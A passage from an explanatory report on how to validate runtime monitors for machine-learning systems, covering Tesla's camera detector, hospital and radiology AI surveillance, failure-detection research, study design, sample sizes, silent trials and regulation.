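A second sensor also costs money and has to work in every car. Tesla could send its detector to existing cars by software update, but adding radar to a car without it would mean fitting new hardware. Radar has its own weaknesses, and packed snow could cover both kinds of sensor at once. A cheaper source of independent information is the car's clock, location and direction of travel, which are enough to calculate when it is heading into a low sun without using a camera image. The system could then rely less on its cameras, though this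 calculation would not reveal dust.

### How hospitals check their AI

When an AI tool fails in a hospital, the failure is rarely as visible as a crash. A missed tumor may be discovered only months later, if at all. Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring of clinical AI as manual, sporadic and reactive, often with clinicians checking average performance. By the time they notice a decline, patients may already have been harmed.

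Dolin and colleagues also cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after release. This suggests that hospitals often have to design the monitoring themselves. The figure doesn't measure how much monitoring takes place, because hospitals may monitor tools that have no plan, and some plans may never be carried out.

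Hospitals may also lack a good baseline for comparison. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 100 commercial AI products for radiology, 64 of which had no peer-reviewed evidence behind them. To monitor for a drop in performance, a hospital needs to know how well the tool performed initially. If it can't find this in published studies, it has to measure performance on its own patients.

What a monitor measures also matters. Guan and colleagues discuss a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. A monitor that tracked only AUC would have missed this. For example, if a model reports half of every patient's true risk, a patient with a 20% risk gets a score of 10%. The order of patients stays the same, so AUC does not change, but a hospital that treats only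 patients who score above 15% would not treat this one.

### Checking AI-drafted radiology reports

Radiologists increasingly use AI to draft reports from scans, then edit the drafts. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, that drafts made radiologists about 20% more efficient with CT scans and 31% more efficient with X-rays, based on eight million reports. She also reported a 40% average improvement in what the company calls enhanced detection. These are the company's own figures, and they measure the benefits of the AI, not how well anyone monitors it.

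In the monitoring Kottler describes, a language model extracts the findings from each radiologist's report and compares them with the AI's findings. This can cover every scan, but it measures agreement, not accuracy, because either the AI or the radiologist could be wrong. Radiologists therefore review a sample of the cases where the two agree and a sample where they disagree, and the company extrapolates from these samples to all cases.

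Reviewing only the cases where the AI and the original radiologist disagreed would miss the errors they both made, just as taking biopsies only from flagged patients left out some errors at the hospital.

This method works best if the radiologist reached a conclusion without the AI's help, which is less likely when the AI drafts the report. Suppose the AI misses a lung nodule in 50 of 1,000 scans. Radiologists who write their own reports find 45 of the 50, so the comparison shows 45 disagreements. Radiologists who edit the AI's drafts may trust them too much and find only 30, so the comparison shows 30 disagreements. The AI then appears to have improved, although it still misses 50 nodules and the number that nobody reports has risen from 5 to 20.

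The review of agreements could reveal this, but only if the reviewers don't see the draft and look at enough cases. With 20 such misses among 970 agreements, a sample of 50 would contain about one. Having radiologists report a random sample of scans without a draft would measure the effect more directly, but would lose some of the time that drafting saves. Kottler similarly says that monitoring should evaluate how people work with the AI as well as the AI itself.

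The drafting model can also change while the scans stay the same. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, took a radiology training exam twice, several months apart, and changed its answers to 25.5% of the questions. Some of those changes may have been random or corrections, so the figure doesn't measure a drop in accuracy. But it shows why a hospital that uses a model hosted by another company should keep a fixed set of scans with known answers and rerun it regularly. The scans need labeling only once, and because they never change, any lasting difference in the results must come from the model or the software around it. The language model that compares the reports needs the same test.

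Mosaic's figures do not include how many AI errors its monitoring found, how many it missed or how quickly it found them. The MMC+ study of chest X-rays at Massachusetts General Hospital is more detailed, with counts of how often performance changed above and below the alarm threshold. But Merkow and colleagues ran that monitor on past scans, so their results don't show how hospital staff would have responded to the alarms.

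### What the law requires

Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving more of their oversight of medical AI from the approval process to real-world use. He expects patients and developers to benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

Dolin and colleagues note that US FDA guidelines on medical software emphasize continued evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. FDA guidance is generally not binding, which may help explain why so few tools have a surveillance plan. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but this is of limited use for detecting a gradual decline in performance, because someone first has to connect a patient's injury with the software.

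The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, under a written plan. The original timetable applied the high-risk rules to most such systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so anyone planning around them should check the version of the Act in force. In Great Britain, rules that took effect in June 2025 require makers of medical devices, including software, to plan and carry out surveillance of their products in use.

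A manufacturer could meet a duty to monitor by collecting data under a written plan and still use a detector that misses most failures in unusual conditions. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for stronger evidence of whether the detector works, including its hits, misses and false alarms. The agency can seek penalties of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million, if Tesla does not answer fully. But NHTSA made the request five years after Tesla introduced the detector, and only after people had crashed.

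## What evidence shows that a monitor can be trusted under new inputs?

The evidence needed depends on what the monitor is claimed to do. Testing whether it can tell old inputs from new ones is enough to show that it detects change. Showing that it detects failures requires labeling the model's answers under the new conditions, including answers that set off no alarm. Showing that its alarms lead to better outcomes requires comparing cases handled with the alarms to similar cases handled without them. For example, a monitor for a medical imaging model could recognize every new scanner but miss most wrong diagnoses, or it could catch the wrong diagnoses but send alerts that nobody reads.

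### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much research on monitors measures how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should instead aim to reject the inputs that the model gets wrong.

One reason to test a monitor on whether it catches wrong answers, rather than whether it detects unfamiliar inputs, is that there is no agreed point at which an input becomes unfamiliar. In one experiment, researchers brightened photographs of animals and vehicles in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. Anyone with the correct labels can count the errors at each step, even if people disagree about which step made the photographs unfamiliar.

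They also simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, on 27 collections of unfamiliar images with two networks each. Some collections showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, so all its answers on them were wrong. In most tests with these collections, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it rejected many correct answers too.

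A detector that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar images still misses the network's errors on familiar ones, so the share of errors it catches depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a network gets 5% of 10,000 familiar images wrong, and all of 10,000 unfamiliar ones. The detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If there are only 500 unfamiliar images, it catches 500 of 1,000 errors, or 50%. Most inputs in everyday use are probably familiar, so a miss rate of 7% may be optimistic.

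The choice of target also changed which of six real monitors looked best. Outside-the-Box, which flags network activations outside their training range, caught the largest share of errors, but this advantage did not appear in a comparison on unfamiliar inputs. The other five monitors used the threshold with the best F1. An operator could find that threshold only by labeling the new inputs, so these monitors would probably do worse in practice.

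Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's confidence and internal features are not reliable signs of unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to separate pictures of dogs from familiar pictures. The AUC was 54%, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In larger networks, keeping only the features most useful for detecting one collection of new images raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average, but features chosen for one collection made detection worse on others. A good result on one kind of unfamiliar image is therefore weak evidence that a monitor detects change in general.

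Later work mostly supports Guérin and colleagues. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at detecting failures. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) notes that a shift does not always lower accuracy, as at the hospital with the Philips scanner. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same target as Guérin and colleagues, defining a good monitor as one that rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

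Guérin and colleagues call their target "out-of-model-scope" detection, but the phrase has since gained a second meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out of scope if the model's internal representation lacks the features that its output normally relies on. Missing features could be a useful warning sign, but someone still has to measure how often they coincide with an error.

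Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a drop in performance only after a first test finds a significant change in the data. This saves effort, but if the first test misses a harmful shift, the performance test never runs. The two input tests usually missed the harmful shift in the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Some of the same researchers have since given novelty detectors a narrower role. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three monitors for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A position check tests whether the aircraft is within the planned limits. An image check compares brightness, color saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. An activation check tests whether the model's internal activations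 resemble those from correct detections.

Dario and colleagues report results as shares of all images, following *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). The model got 20% of 2,212 test images wrong. Dividing the reported results by the shares of wrong and right answers gives the rates in this table.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Precision of alarms |
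|---|---|---|---|
| Position check | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image check | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Activation check | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give a precision of 20%, so the position and image checks were hardly better than chance. The monitors' gains nearly add up, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other. But the gains would also nearly add up if the monitors rejected images at random.

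They then altered the images with five kinds of artificial corruption at three strengths. With the strongest noise, the model got 82% of the images wrong. The image check caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. The activation check rejected 6% of the wrong answers and 46% of the right ones, the reverse of what a monitor should do. This is probably because the activation check examines only the runways the model marks, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway completely.

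Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice. They also say these monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Designing a validation study

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a model that reads chest X-rays together with referral notes and wants to know whether a monitor catches the model's wrong answers.

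The study starts with a written definition of failure, such as a missed or invented finding that would change a patient's treatment. Two radiologists judge each case without seeing the model's answer or the monitor's score. For a robot or a car, reviewers would also mark when the failure began.

Next, the team sets aside whole hospitals, scanners, question types and months. A random split would put very similar cases on both sides and make the new inputs look easier than they are. For this reason, Dario and colleagues divided their images by runway, using 22 runways for training, 5 for validation and 79 others for testing.

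The test should include changes to each modality alone and to both together. For example, using four versions of each X-ray (clean and three levels of blur) and four versions of each note (complete and three levels of missing text) gives 16 combinations. The team should also pair some notes with the wrong X-rays. A radiologist has to recheck the heavily altered cases, because a strong blur can remove the finding that made the original answer correct.

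A monitor's results should be reported separately for each condition. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) made small random changes to a robot model's weights and used disagreement among the resulting versions as a warning sign. They ran 500 attempts in each of 12 conditions and set thresholds using only successful attempts under familiar conditions. When they moved the objects, the monitor's AUC was 96% in tasks about spatial relationships but 64% in tasks about handling different objects. Another monitor, which compared several plans from the unaltered model, scored 94% on the first set of tasks and 48% on the second, which is no better than guessing. An average over the two sets would hide that failure.

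The study also needs harmless shifts to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. In the strongest artificial fog, the runway model still got 71% of images right, but the image check rejected 94% of those correctly classified images. For a monitor that judges whole streams, each shift is one observation. A coin flip would classify five independent shifts correctly about 3% of the time, so the monitor would need to classify at least about five shifts correctly, some harmful and some harmless, to show that it does better than guessing.

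Some baselines are very easy to include. One raises an alarm on every case, and in one of the robot tests it had a higher F1 score than trained monitors. Another raises as many alarms as the monitor being tested, but on randomly chosen cases. A third uses the model's own confidence, which Li and colleagues found was still competitive with more elaborate scores.

The team then sets the threshold and the criteria for success before it sees any test results. Mohammad and Younis did something similar when they predicted which vision-language models would fail. They published a cryptographic fingerprint of their predictions before the models answered the test questions, so that any later change to the predictions could be detected.

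### How many failures the test needs

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of failures, it has to catch all of 59 independent failures. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With one miss, the test needs 93 failures:

0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 5.0%.

The team has to choose in advance how many failures to include in the test. If it plans for 59 and extends the test to 93 after a single miss, it will pass a monitor that misses 5% of failures about 7.5% of the time. Even a good monitor can fail these tests by chance. One that misses 1% of failures has a 55% chance of catching all 59 and a 76% chance of missing at most one of 93.

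If the model gets 1% of answers wrong, finding 59 failures takes about 5,900 random cases. Testing the 16 combinations of blur and missing text separately would require 944 failures, 59 for each. Pooling the combinations would require fewer failures but could hide a serious weakness. If failures were spread evenly across the combinations, a monitor that missed half the failures in one and none in the others would have an overall miss rate of about 3%.

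The failures also have to be independent. If a car's cameras fail for ten seconds in fog, the hundreds of frames from those seconds are closer to one failure than to hundreds. When m failing frames come from each drive, and the monitor's results within a drive have a correlation of ρ, n frames are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 600 failing frames, 20 from each of 30 drives, and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 57, just short of the 59 needed.

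If the hospitals want to make the broader claim that the monitor will work at almost any new hospital, each hospital tested counts as one observation, however many X-rays it supplies. Few teams could test 59 hospitals. A claim about one named hospital is much easier to support, and it is often all that hospital needs.

### How many alarms are real

The precision of alarms depends on how often the model fails as well as on the monitor. If π is the share of cases that fail, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

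precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

The table applies this to a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, for 1,000 cases.

| Share of failures | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Researchers often build test sets in which about half the cases are failures, because this makes both error rates easier to measure. Precision on such a test set would be much higher than an operator would see with a model that fails 1% of the time. At that failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real.

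### Do artificial corruptions predict natural ones?

Adding blur or fog to photographs by computer is easier than collecting photographs taken in real fog. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's performance on artificial corruptions predicts its performance on real ones. They took models that divide street scenes into regions such as road and car, and compared each model's performance on 15 artificial corruptions with its performance on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night.

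Across models, average performance on images with artificial conditions had a correlation of 0.76 with average performance on images with real ones. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but 0.35 for fog, and performance under artificial brightness changes had a correlation of only 0.27 with performance at night. Performance under artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than performance under artificial fog did.

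Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones overall. That seems fair for comparing many models across many conditions. But an operator with one model and one monitor needs to know how many failures the monitor will miss in real fog. Even a high correlation across models isn't enough to estimate this, because every model could do much worse in real fog than in artificial fog without changing the ranking.

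Mohammad and Younis had more success with edits that each isolate one cause of error. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually surround it, and asked models whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph, to cancel out errors caused by the editing itself. They also pasted misleading words onto images. The results predicted which models would be fooled by real handwritten stickers, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models not used to design the method. They also predicted which models would report objects that weren't there in unedited photographs.

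In tests on new photographs with mostly misleading questions, choosing a model by this method lowered the error rate from 30.4% to 18.8% on two collections. It did not improve results on a third, although Mohammad and Younis had predicted it would.

Both studies tested models, not monitors, but one result suggests a risk for monitors that rely on confidence. When text in the image denied that a visible object was there, choosing the most confident model gave an error rate more than 40 points higher than the best model's. Misled models often stay confident, so a confidence monitor that did well on blurred images could still fail on a photograph with a misleading sign.

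Artificial corruptions help the team find weaknesses early and measure how a monitor responds as a change gets stronger. The final test should include some natural examples of each important shift, and the team should report detection and false-alarm rates separately for natural and artificial examples.

### Running the monitor silently

In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases, but the people handling them don't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this as testing in the intended clinical setting without affecting patient care. To test a monitor this way, a hospital would keep using the model with its existing safeguards and record the monitor's alarms without showing them to anyone treating the patients.

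*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows that a live test can reveal a failure that a test on the original data missed, although the study tested a diagnostic model and not a monitor. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUC was 90% on a random fifth of the original data but 50% in the silent trial. Its detection rate in the trial would have looked excellent on its own, but it was 100% only because the model flagged all 523 kidneys.

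The team first suspected differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for these barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 85%. After retraining, the AUC was about 91% in a second silent trial.

Kwong and colleagues had set the threshold on earlier data to detect 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery. Once the format matched again, the model ranked kidneys well, as measured by AUC, but at that threshold it still flagged about 70% of the kidneys that did not need surgery, compared with 31% in the original test.

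Small groups remained a weakness. In the second trial, the model caught all six of the girls' kidneys that needed surgery, and Kwong and colleagues count this toward the model's safety. But six out of six is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%, even if all six kidneys came from different patients.

To find the failures a monitor misses, the hospital has to label a random sample of the cases without alarms. Suppose the monitor raises 5,850 alarms in 100,000 cases, and radiologists find that 900 of them are real failures. They also check 1,000 of the other 94,150 cases and find no failures. The true failure rate among the cases without alarms could still be 0.3%, or about 280 missed failures, so the hospital can claim only that the monitor detects at least 76% of failures. To claim at least 95%, radiologists would have to check about 6,000 cases without alarms and find no failures.

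A silent trial can also reveal mistakes in how a team chose its earlier test cases. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, gives the example of a test set that excluded patients based on information that wasn't available when the model made its prediction. But silent trials aren't guaranteed to be high quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that there are no clear guidelines for them and that researchers run and measure them in very different ways.

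### Do the alarms improve outcomes?

A silent trial can't show whether alarms help, because nobody responds to them. When staff do see the alarms, they may ignore a correct one or change a correct diagnosis because of a false one. *AI as an intervention* argues that researchers should ideally measure a clinical AI system's effect on patients in a randomized trial, as with any other intervention.

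For the X-ray monitor, the hospital could show alarms for a random half of the cases and count harmful errors in both halves. If harmful errors occur in 1% of cases without alarms and the alarms cut this to 0.5%, the trial needs about 4,700 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the same radiologists handle both groups, the alarms may change how they read the cases without alarms, so it may be better to randomize by radiologist or by week, although that would require even more cases.

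When a randomized trial is impractical, there are easier ways to test a monitor. If staff see an alarm only above a certain score, the hospital can compare outcomes for cases just above and just below that score, which should otherwise be very similar. *DEPLOYR* suggests this design for hospital models. In robotics and aviation, researchers can run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes, and count the accidents it prevents and the unnecessary interruptions it causes. The simulation must realistically represent how people respond.

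Evidence on outcomes is rare even for the models that monitors are meant to check. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only 3 of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices (reported by HealthDay, 2026).

### What a formal guarantee adds

A formal guarantee covers every condition that meets its assumptions, including those the team did not think to test. It can also show before release that there is too little data to support a target, as happened in some of the robot experiments.

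The guarantee holds only if its assumptions hold, such as the exchangeability that conformal thresholds need, and it limits only the type of error it is defined for. No guarantee of this kind covers what people do after an alarm.

Podolinsky and colleagues also use their joint limits on false alarms and early misses to calculate a lower bound on precision, the share of alarms that are real. They put the guaranteed detection rate and the maximum false-alarm rate into the precision formula. In their tests, this bound was between 58% and 71%. It held in every certified run on familiar tasks and in 70 to 100% of runs on unseen tasks, where the guarantee no longer applied.

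This bound also depends on how often the robot fails. With a guaranteed detection rate of 65% and a false alarm rate of at most 50%, the bound is 57% if half of all attempts fail, but 1.3% if only 1% fail. An operator who quotes the bound has to know the failure rate in actual use.

### When the evidence expires

Updating a model can invalidate the evidence for trusting its monitor, even if the inputs stay the same. Guérin and colleagues point out that the ideal monitor is specific to one model, because different models make different mistakes. Guan and colleagues describe how updating a medical model with new data can make it worse at cases that resemble older ones. Tests on the old version's errors don't show whether the monitor can detect these new errors.

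Improving a model weakens the evidence for its monitor because fewer failures remain to test the monitor on. If an update lowers the error rate from 10% to 2%, the same 1,000 test cases contain 20 failures instead of 100. A monitor that catches all 20 could still miss up to about 14% of failures, at 95% confidence. Its alarms also become less reliable. If it detects 90% of failures and falsely flags 5% of correct outputs, the share of alarms that flag real failures falls from 67% to 27%.

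A new sensor changes the monitor's inputs as well as the model's, and Kwong and colleagues' experience suggests that a new file format can do the same. A new task or user group can change the false-alarm rate, which failures occur and how often. In all these cases, the team needs new labeled examples from the changed conditions, followed by a short silent trial. If only the model has changed, the team can reuse its old inputs and their correct answers, but it must run the new model on them and count the failures again.

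Time alone can also make evidence out of date, though no single time limit fits every model. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predict deaths in hospital stayed useful for more than a year but gradually got worse. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the original data into training and test sets, poorly predicted how long they would stay useful. A small random sample of labeled cases every month would show more directly when a new validation study is due.

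Computing time is rarely the obstacle to updating a monitor. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor trains in about seven seconds and recalibrates in a few milliseconds, but collecting and labeling new failures takes much longer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in hospitals, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice.

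### The least evidence for each claim

The figures in this table are minimums for independent cases, with thresholds fixed in advance.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects a certain kind of change | Its alarm rates on unchanged inputs and on natural examples of that change, including wrongly paired inputs if the claim covers them |
| It tells harmful shifts from harmless ones | Correct verdicts on at least five independent shifts, some of each kind, with labels to show which were harmful |
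| It misses fewer than 5% of failures in a certain condition | 59 failures from that condition, all caught, or 93 with one miss, and a false-alarm rate low enough to rule out a monitor that flags everything |
| It works at new sites in general | The same test at many held-out sites, with each site counted as one observation |
| Most of its alarms are real | Labels for a random sample of alarms from live use |
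| It misses few failures in live use | Labels for a random sample of cases without alarms, often thousands |
| Its alarms lead to better outcomes | A randomized trial, or another fair comparison of outcomes with and without the alarms |
| It still works after a change of model, sensor, task or user group | A new test of the same claim under the changed conditions |
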